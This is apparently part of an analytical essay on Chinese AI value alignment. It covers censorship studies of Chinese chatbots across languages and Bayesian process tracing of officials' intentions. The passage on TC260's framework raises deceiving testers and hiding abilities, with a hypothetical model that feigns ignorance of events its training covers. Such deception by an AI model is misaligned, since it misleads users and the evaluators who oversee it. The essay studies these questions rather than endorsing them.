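*Adversarial Alignment* has a narrower aim. Its researchers, at Minzu University of China in Beijing, want a model that is consistent on sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity. Their prompts ask for answers in line with China's national conditions and ideology.

They began with a Chinese adaptation of Meta's Llama 3 and trained it further on 33.7 gigabytes of text, including official news, government websites, policies and published books. They also turned documents such as Foreign Ministry press briefings into questions and answers. In one exercise, the model learned to rebut the statement that Pakistan is neutral on Taiwan.

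Three other models then produced 64,238 more training examples. The first wrote provocative questions about sensitive words, such as the name of a disputed island. The second answered them from China's point of view. The third removed answers that were evasive, incomplete or contrary to the required values.

They scored the finished model, VC-LLM, on 174 questions in each language. An answer that fully matched mainstream Chinese values and took China's perspective earned five points, a neutral answer earned three, and an answer completely contrary to those values earned one. Failing to answer earned zero, so the model scored lower for avoiding a question about Taiwan than for contradicting Beijing.

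| Model | Average score in Chinese | Average score in English |
|---|---|---|
| VC-LLM | 4.80 | 4.59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.40 | 3.60 |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 3.91 | 1.92 |
| GPT-4o | 2.86 | 2.10 |

The scores measure how closely answers follow a position. A small version of Qwen did the marking, and it agreed exactly with human markers about 87 percent of the time. The researchers treated weaker adherence in English as a defect and largely removed it, which they would not have done if they had wanted foreigners to hear a milder message. But VC-LLM is a university project, and nothing indicates that officials asked for it.

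*Adversarial Alignment* does not present these answers as human values, and a claim to an island would be hard to present as a local form of something all people believe. The paper says that most earlier work aligned models with "globally recognized values" and neglected values specific to sensitive subjects. It describes its method as a general framework, with China as one application. That description suits the sovereignty variant.

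### American morals in Chinese models

Commercial Chinese models do not seem to have absorbed a distinctively Chinese morality. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries, using two established surveys:

- **The Moral Foundations Questionnaire** has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants.
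- **The World Values Survey** asks whether various actions are justifiable. The researchers used 19 of its questions, on subjects such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism, with answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants.

Each model answered in Chinese and in English, and as a Chinese citizen, an American citizen or neither. The researchers repeated every combination 20 times and averaged the answers. They measured how closely each model's pattern of answers resembled each person's, on a scale where 1 means identical.

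All twenty models resembled the American participants more than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey, models were on average 0.30 closer to the Americans, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, a model's country of origin made no significant difference to the gap. Matching a model's language or assigned nationality to the participants' raised the similarity by at most about 0.04.

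Much of the gap came from a few subjects. The models and the Americans gave very high ratings to statements about care, while Chinese participants rated them about average. They were also more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese participants were, and less accepting of corporal punishment. Chinese models were slightly more tolerant of homosexuality than American models.

Haslett and colleagues can only guess at the causes, because companies keep their training data secret. One possible cause is that about half of the text on the internet is in English. Chinese developers may also have trained on the output of American models, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. The standard practice of training models to be harmless probably pushes them towards high ratings for care. This fits Yi and Xie's finding that tuned models favour care and fairness over loyalty and authority.

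The researchers conclude that Chinese models tend to reinforce American values despite Beijing's directive on socialist ones. Their conclusion holds for personal morality, but the surveys barely cover the subjects of the directive. The researchers left out questions on topics such as political regimes because the data lacked Chinese participants' answers. The twelve values include no position on divorce or casual sex, and a company won't get in trouble with the CAC if its chatbot is relaxed about either. The study therefore shows that the content rules cover little of a model's morality, but not whether they work on politics.

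### Political answers in two languages

The three readings are about officials, so they apply to chatbots only indirectly. But if officials' intentions did shape how companies train their models, we would expect these patterns:

| Reading | Expected answers from a Chinese model |
|---|---|
| Two-audience | The Party line in Chinese and milder answers in English |
| Synthesis | The same values in both languages, perhaps defended as values everyone shares |
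| Layering | Uneven answers that depend on the company, its filters and its data, with no consistent division by audience |

The sovereignty variant, under which a model should follow local values wherever people use it, would predict that a model's behavior differs by country. The language of a question is a poor proxy for the user's country, since many people in China ask questions in English and many people abroad ask in Chinese.

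In July 2025, Colville, of the China Media Project, questioned three Chinese models, GLM-4.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, in English. When he asked them to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, GLM and DeepSeek named none and described the government's work to protect the traditions of all ethnic groups. Qwen suggested some programmes, but added government-sponsored ones and praised cultural appreciation "within the boundary of maintaining national unity and social harmony". When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, GLM denied that there had been any such process.

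These answers count against a clean division of audiences, because an English speaker received the Party line on a fairly harmless question. But Colville reports only a few answers from each model, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

*The party's AI* reports a larger test. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) wrote it with money from the Human Rights Foundation for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that the Australian government helped to found. They showed 200 photographs to DeepSeek VL2, Baidu's Ernie, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, Zhipu's GLM, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The photographs included Tiananmen, Falun Gong protests and Party leaders, along with some control images that China's censors would have little reason to ban. The researchers asked the models for descriptions in English, in the simplified characters of the mainland and in the traditional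 characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Qwen's behaviour depended heavily on who was running it. Through Alibaba's international service, it responded to fewer than 30 percent of the sensitive pictures and often returned an error about "inappropriate content". It also failed to respond to about 15 percent of a control group that mainly showed protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches. An American company's copy of the same model responded to 98 percent of the pictures in English, but to 80 percent of the sensitive pictures in simplified Chinese and 65 percent in traditional Chinese. That copy's refusals probably come from the model's training, since they appeared without Alibaba's filter.

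The Interim Measures do not apply to services closed to the mainland public, yet Alibaba's international service was the most heavily filtered version. If officials or companies had planned a milder Chinese AI for foreigners, we would expect to find it there. However, Ryan and colleagues could not rule out that some of the requests went to servers in China, so Alibaba may have used the same filter everywhere.

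Other results look more like the two-audience pattern. Ryan and colleagues showed Ernie a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London. In English, it mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group, but in simplified Chinese it warned the user to resist the infiltration of cults. Qwen linked a march for the Dalai Lama to a struggle for Tibetan autonomy and human rights in English, but in traditional Chinese it mostly affirmed China's territorial integrity. ChatGPT's answers about the march were almost identical in the two languages.

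But the pattern does not always hold. When shown pictures of senior officials who had suddenly lost their posts under Xi, Ernie refused to answer prompts in English, gave the official line in simplified Chinese and was most open in traditional Chinese. No sensible plan for managing foreign opinion would produce that. The answers seem to come from several filters and bodies of training data acting at once. This is roughly what we would expect from the layering reading, although that reading is about ministries rather than the engineers who build the models.

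*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) is the most careful measurement of refusals. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, a hundred times each. Asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie 32 and ChatGLM 10. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general weakness at answering questions does not fully explain the Chinese models' refusals.

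All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models that Pan and Xu tested in English (all except Ernie) therefore did not answer freely just because the questions were in English. Pan and Xu warn that they cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM refused less, which may be because the version tested predated the Measures, but its origins in academic research might also explain the difference.

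*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a newer study of four Chinese models, finds that the form of non-compliance also changes with language. When the models didn't comply in English, they typically refused openly. In Chinese they more often deflected, for example by sending the user to official channels or hedging heavily. Deflections made up 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Counting only refusals would therefore underestimate how much information Chinese users miss.

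### Spillover from training

A model's answers can differ between languages even if no company intends it. The most recent peer-reviewed evidence is *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026), which reports six studies of how government control of the media affects AI. The researchers gave an open model extra training on Chinese media content that the state had coordinated, and its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. They then questioned commercial models and found more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

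This weakens the case for a deliberate two-audience policy. If censors and state newspapers have shaped much of the Chinese text online, a model trained on it will tend to be more favorable to Beijing in Chinese, whoever built it. Its English answers will be more critical because foreigners wrote more of the English text. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, which compares how models rate political figures, notes that a developer's home region influences its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, so researchers cannot easily separate the effect of region from that of language.

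Spillover can also run the other way and carry the Party line into English. Training a large model is expensive, so a company has good reason to train it once, satisfy the CAC and release much the same model abroad. The national standard also requires test questions in every language that a registered service supports, so a developer may have to teach the model the official position in English for users in China. Users abroad who download the model then get the same answers.

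On this account, the English answers in Colville's test are a by-product of domestic rules, though officials may like the result. The answers still count against the strongest version of the two-audience reading, in which foreigners see only the language of shared human values. But they don't support the synthesis reading, because a model can repeat the Party line in English without anyone believing that it expresses what all people value.

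We learn even less from these tests about what officials believe. The CAC sets bans and pass marks, companies choose the training methods, and the models pick up values from the data that neither chose, including a tolerance of homosexuality that Chinese survey participants do not share. Most of the tested models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Some answers are hard to attribute to any official policy, cynical or sincere. Pan and Xu found that one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel peace laureate who died in Chinese custody, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek refused to give them travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions near there praise Mao, but officials are unlikely to want to keep tourists away.

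## What evidence would tell the readings apart

Much of the evidence so far fits more than one reading. A diplomat who leaves core socialist values out of a speech may be hiding them, may think that "common values" already covers them, or may work for a ministry that never uses the phrase. Evidence supports a reading only if it is more likely under that reading than under the others.

### Process tracing

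Political scientists often explain single events by process tracing. They work out what each explanation implies about how the event happened, then look for those details. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, asks two things about each prediction. A prediction is certain if the explanation must produce the result, and unique if no rival explanation would. This gives four kinds of test:

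- **Hoop tests** are certain but not unique. A murder suspect must have been in the state on the day, but so were many innocent people. The two-audience reading requires that someone who handled the foreign texts knew about the domestic rules. The CAC published both the Interim Measures and the Global AI Governance Initiative, so the reading survives, but the others do too.
- **Smoking-gun tests** are unique but not certain. A suspect holding a smoking gun is in trouble, but one without a gun may still be guilty. A leaked instruction to keep the two meanings apart would be evidence of this kind.
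- **Doubly decisive tests** are both certain and unique, such as film from a bank's security camera. The complete drafting file of the Initiative would come closest.
- **Straw-in-the-wind tests** are neither. Van Evera admits that most predictions in his field belong here, and so do most of the comparisons of Chinese texts.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, consider these categories unnecessary, because evidence supports an explanation by degrees. They prefer to use Bayes' rule:

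P(Rᵢ | E) = P(Rᵢ) P(E | Rᵢ) / Σⱼ P(Rⱼ) P(E | Rⱼ)

Here P(Rᵢ) is the probability of a reading before we see the evidence E, and P(E | Rᵢ) is how likely the evidence would be if that reading were true. The denominator adds up the same product for every reading, so the results total 100 percent. To estimate P(E | Rᵢ), a researcher imagines that a reading is true and asks how surprising the evidence would be. Fairfield and Charman also insist on comparing specific rival readings. "The two-audience reading is false" is too vague to predict anything, because we would expect different evidence under the synthesis and layering readings.

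### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose the three readings start out equally probable, and we then find that an AI text for foreign governments omits core socialist values. We would expect this omission under the two-audience reading, so we set its likelihood at 0.9. Under the layering reading, diplomats copy from earlier diplomatic texts, which rarely mention the phrase, so 0.8 seems fair. Officials who hold the synthesis view might mention socialist values or think it unnecessary, so we use 0.5. Dividing each likelihood by their total of 2.2 gives probabilities of about 41 percent for two-audience, 23 for synthesis and 36 for layering.

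Now suppose we instead find a leaked instruction telling drafters to keep the two meanings apart. Its likelihood is 0.3 on the two-audience reading, because officials might never write such an instruction down, or it might never leak. We can allow only 0.02 for synthesis, in case a cautious official wanted to avoid an unsettled point of doctrine, and 0.03 for layering, in case one office was tidying up its own vocabulary.

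| | Two-audience | Synthesis | Layering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the omission alone | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| After the leaked instruction alone | 86% | 6% | 9% |
| After a search that finds no instruction | 26% | 37% | 37% |

The leaked instruction would distinguish the two-audience reading from layering much better than the omission, although it was less likely to turn up. The strength of evidence depends on the ratio between its likelihoods under the two readings. Fairfield and Charman express this ratio in decibels, by taking its base-ten logarithm and multiplying by ten, so that researchers can compare evidence with sounds. The omission favours the two-audience reading by about half a decibel, and people can barely hear a change of three. The instruction favours it by ten. Fairfield and Charman suggest about thirty decibels for decisive evidence,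 so even the leaked instruction would leave some doubt.

The result also depends on the guesses. If we think an office could easily issue such an instruction for tidiness, and raise the layering figure from 0.03 to 0.1, the two-audience reading falls from 86 to 71 percent. Someone who initially gave that reading only 10 percent, and split the rest equally, would move to 57 percent on the original figures. Fairfield and Charman accept that numbers in this kind of research are partly arbitrary. The numbers are useful for showing where people disagree, since two analysts can agree about a document and still differ over how surprising it would be under layering.

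Finding no leaked Chinese instruction should lower our confidence in the two-audience reading a little, from 33 to 26 percent in the example in the table's last row, and only if someone has actually looked. The drop is small because a secret instruction could exist without leaking. Van Evera describes a dispute over whether American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 to seize the Philippines. Their diaries and letters do not mention a plot, which convinces some historians that there was none, while others reply that good conspirators leave no records. He also notes that nobody has found a written order from Hitler for the Holocaust, yet historians agree that he ordered it.

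Chinese diplomats reuse one another's wording, so once we have seen one text omit socialist values, the next four omissions are hardly surprising on any reading. Fairfield and Charman account for this kind of dependence by asking how likely each new piece of evidence is given what we already know. If we instead treated the five omissions as independent, the same arithmetic would give 62 percent for two-audience, 3 percent for synthesis and 35 percent for layering.

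Bayes' rule also assumes that only one explanation is true, but officials may have drifted into the double usage and exploited it later. Fairfield and Charman therefore list such mixtures as separate explanations, an approach that *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) defends against critics. The date of a leaked instruction then matters. One written before the Initiative in October 2023 would support the view that officials planned the double usage from the start, but one written in 2026 would fit the mixture just as well.

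### The missing evidence, ranked

The ranking here is by how far each kind of evidence could move the odds, regardless of how hard it is to get.

| Evidence | Would favour two-audience if | Would favour synthesis if | Would favour layering if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafting records | Someone cut socialist values because foreigners would read the text | Someone noted that the common values already cover them | Nobody raised the question |
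| 2. Guidance to translators | A central office prescribed wording by audience in order to hide a meaning | The guidance explained one list through the other | Each agency kept its own glossary |
| 3. Conflicts between the meanings | Content control won and officials concealed it | Officials argued from shared values and sometimes gave way | The outcome depended on which agency handled the case |
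| 4. Internal speeches and teaching materials | Leaders called the common values a phrase for foreigners | Leaders explained socialist values as a form of them | Each department taught only its own list |
| 5. Direct questions | Officials avoided the link abroad but spoke of it differently at home | Officials who had not conferred gave the same explanation | Officials from different agencies contradicted one another |

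Drafting records almost certainly exist, because seven bodies had to agree on the Interim Measures and somebody must have prepared the Initiative before Xi announced it. Outsiders cannot see them. For domestic rules, researchers can compare the public draft with the final text, but the Initiative had no public draft. They could also interview retired officials and the academics who advise them, although Mokry's *What's Lost in Translation?* reports that fieldwork and direct conversations in China have become much harder. Foreign governments may hold some of the evidence. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed at Britain's AI summit in November 2023, mentions "alignment with human intent", and British officials presumably kept the other delegations' comments. Britain normally releases such papers after twenty years.

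Some guidance to translators is public. In September 2015 three ministries issued a joint statement on how to translate the name of the Belt and Road programme. According to The Diplomat's *Is China's 'Belt and Road' a Strategy?* (2015), they required "initiative", in the singular, and ruled out "strategy", "project", "program" and "agenda". Yet an article published by WITA, a trade association in Washington, reports that directives to officials describe the Belt and Road as an "economic strategy".

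That is weaker evidence for two vocabularies than it looks, and it concerns another subject. The ministries published their statement, and the public Chinese document from that March had already used the word for "initiative" (倡议), so "initiative" is also the accurate translation. The WITA article stresses organisation. An office in the state planning commission drafts the programme's documents, and the commission outranks the Foreign Ministry but has no authority over foreign policy. This arrangement is much closer to layering. So even a leaked instruction about AI wording might be ambiguous unless it gave a reason.

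Other guidance points towards literal translation. Melbourne Asia Review's *The potential risks of standardising China's translated foreign affairs discourse* describes two state databases, begun in 2014 and 2018, that prescribe English equivalents for political phrases. Officials treat a literal translation as a sign of professional and ideological loyalty, even when the English sounds odd. This counts against a two-audience plan that depends on changing words in translation, although a phrase already vague in Chinese would stay vague. An easy first step would be to look up how the databases translate "common values of all humanity" and "value alignment", and whether they connect either phrase to socialist values.

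Mokry's study provides a baseline for judging translations of AI texts. She compared passages from 91 Chinese foreign policy speeches and documents, issued between 2013 and 2019, with their official English versions. More than half contained differences. Where the meaning changed substantively, the Chinese version signalled more ambitions at odds with existing international rules in 70 percent of cases. Careless translators would not err so consistently in one direction, so this gives some support to the idea that officials generally soften texts for foreigners. A softened AI text would therefore not be unusual.

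Mokry says researchers still need to uncover the motives. In *Translators and traitors*, Bell (2022) offers some innocent explanations, including that the Foreign Ministry often translates paraphrases of what leaders said. He adds that the English may sometimes be closer to what diplomats told other governments, because the Chinese version is more about the ministry's image at home. Repeating Mokry's comparison for AI would not take much work. When she tried Google Translate and DeepL on her texts, they caught all the differences in degree and about 95 and 97 percent of the substantive ones.

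Conflicts between the two meanings would be the most useful public evidence, because officials would have to put one ahead of the other. Version 3.0 of TC260's Framework, released in September 2026, may lead to such a conflict. It treats deceiving testers and hiding abilities as warning signs, but developers satisfy the content rules partly with models that deflect political questions. Suppose a model claims not to know about an event that its training data covers. If TC260 wrote a test for deception that such a model failed, human control would have taken priority over content control. If it exempted political subjects in a Chinese annex that it left out of the English version, that would favour the two-audience reading. Researchers could look for such exemptions in draft standards, which TC260 publishes for comment.

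A dispute abroad would also test the sovereignty variant. If a foreign regulator ordered a Chinese company to stop its chatbot from giving Beijing's account of Taiwan, Chinese officials should, on this variant, accept the order as that country's choice. If they instead protested that the chatbot's answers were simply correct, they would be holding another country to Chinese values. There does not seem to be a clear case of either response yet.

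Internal speeches reach the public only as summaries or after a delay. Party school textbooks and study guides for cadres are easier to find, and researchers could search them for any passage that connects AI, socialist values and human values. Such a passage, like the 2024 study guide, would be weaker evidence of what officials believe than a record of them arguing over a draft.

Direct questions are the easiest to ask but the least informative. Fairfield and Charman recommend recording testimony as "this source said X" and then asking how likely the source would be to say it under each explanation. In their example, a president's adviser says that public appeals persuaded a legislature to pass a pension reform. He would say so if it were true, but he might also say so if the president's chief of staff had bribed the legislators. Similarly, a Chinese diplomat would call socialist values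 China's expression of human values if the synthesis were sincere, but might also do so if the ambiguity were strategic.

Researchers could learn more by putting the same hard case to people from the CAC, the Foreign Ministry and the industry ministry, separately and in Chinese, than by asking one diplomat for a definition. Contradictory answers would support the layering reading. Agreement would count mainly against layering, since officials with a prepared line would agree whether or not they believed it. Unofficial meetings between Chinese and foreign experts would be a good place to start, because participants can speak a little more freely there than at the UN.

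### Audiences that overlap

The two-audience reading would be easier to test if Chinese and foreign readers saw different texts. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) draws on more than 60 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, estimates that coverage of two of the essays reached more than a million readers each. About 85 percent of the items took no position on the essays, and most treated their warnings seriously. State media picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed another.

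Chinese readers encounter ideas about loss of control through sources other than diplomats. When a Chinese official uses those ideas at home, he may be repeating something his listeners have already read, which weakens any claim that the language is meant only for foreigners.

Only 43 percent of the items mentioned rivalry between the United States and China, though it is a central theme of all four essays. One prominent financial outlet published a nearly complete translation of an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but cut the paragraph that named the Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Duff thinks individual writers and editors made these choices, since the originals are freely available in China and some articles discuss the Party directly.

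Many people censored themselves without being told to, and the resulting pattern looks as if someone had instructed them. Chinese officials and translators presumably censor themselves too, so a consistent omission in AI texts is quite likely if the layering reading is right, and the invented figure of 0.8 may even be too low.

Foreigners also read what Chinese officials write for one another. In 2025 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called Beijing's English translations "never right" and urged colleagues to go back to the Chinese, according to the South China Morning Post's *'Never right'* (2025). A careful official must now assume that a foreign analyst will translate anything he publishes, so researchers can no longer assume that a text is candid because it is in Chinese. They have to judge its intended audience by other signs, such as where officials launch it and which standards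 follow it, as Sheehan and Singer did for version 2.0 of the Framework.

Older Chinese texts are more useful here because fewer foreigners were paying attention. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites a 2015 article by Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, about machines that might surpass the human brain. Huang was hopeful but wrote that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". Logogram adds that many of the later warnings by Huang and two other leading scientists come from speeches given in Chinese to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. Those warnings are therefore unlikely to have been meant to fool foreigners. But these scientists were talking about control, and their sincerity is weak evidence of what propaganda officials believe about values.

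### Sincerity under censorship

The synthesis reading is about belief, which is hard to observe where the wrong opinion can end a career. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for hiding one's real views under social or political pressure, and used it to explain why the Soviet system's rapid decline surprised many people. When everybody professes loyalty, even insiders cannot tell which colleagues are sincere. So a former official might be wrong in saying that nobody in his ministry believed the doctrine.

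Researchers have tried to measure the problem among ordinary Chinese citizens with list experiments. They give one group three harmless statements and ask how many each person agrees with, without asking which. A second group gets the same three plus a sensitive one. The difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it. In online surveys in 2020, about 94 percent of respondents said they supported Xi when asked directly. The list experiment's estimate was between 65 and 70 percent.

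Not all the evidence points this way. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) mentions experiments in which Chinese citizens did not give more politically correct answers after researchers told them the survey had links to the Party. Support for the leadership also differs from belief in a theory about values, since people can dislike the government and still think Chinese values are a form of human values.

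The evidence about people inside the system is thinner and harder to interpret. In the 2020 surveys, Party members were about ten points more supportive than others even when they could answer indirectly, so some of their loyalty is probably real. But in a list experiment in Beijing, probationary Party members and government employees were among those more inclined to censor themselves. The officials who draft AI texts belong to the group with the most to lose. There are also too few of them for a list experiment, which needs hundreds of answers to produce a meaningful difference between averages.

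No survey seems to have asked senior officials whether they believe the doctrine of common values. Their answers would be weaker evidence than whether they act on that belief when doing so is risky. It would be hard to call an official a cynic if he risked his superiors' displeasure by objecting that a content rule conflicted with the common values. Such an objection would probably appear only in internal papers.

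### What opened archives have shown

Historians of the Soviet Union have been able to compare official wording with internal papers. After Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Moscow justified the invasion with principles that the West called the Brezhnev Doctrine. *Ideology and the Cold War* (Kramer, 1999) explains that Soviet leaders rejected "abstract sovereignty" and said the troops were defending Czechoslovakia's sovereignty as a socialist state. They gave a socialist meaning to a word that every government uses, much as the synthesis reading supposes Chinese officials have done with human values.

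Transcripts of Politburo meetings show that Moscow worried about Czechoslovakia's military loyalty before the invasion. In May 1968 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that the country was becoming "a second Romania", which would be enough to destroy the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. Many scholars had concluded from the doctrine's language that ideology was the main reason for the invasion, and some thought that Moscow had not worried about Czechoslovakia's loyalty at all. Kramer finds that military worries mattered as much as ideological ones. The doctrine was apparently sincere, but it gave only the ideological reason. Internal Chinese papers on AI could easily show something similar, that officials believe socialist values are human values and also find the claim useful abroad.

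The Soviet transcripts explain the invasion better than they explain the choice of words, and opened archives do not always settle an argument. The historians John Gaddis and Odd Arne Westad both cite Stalin's approval of North Korea's attack on the South in 1950 as proof that ideology drove him, but Gaddis thinks Mao's victory in China had made Stalin euphoric, and Westad thinks it had made him jealous. Kramer, using the newer documents, finds that Stalin could have approved the attack simply because it looked like an easy way to expand Soviet power. He warns that leaders may not write down their real motives, and may not always know them.

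Historians are still revising their views of Soviet leaders. According to a review on the history website Bunk, Sergey Radchenko used a "deluge" of Kremlin papers released over the past decade to reinterpret Soviet foreign policy as a search for legitimacy. In his account, Stalin wanted a better reputation abroad without weakening his security at home.
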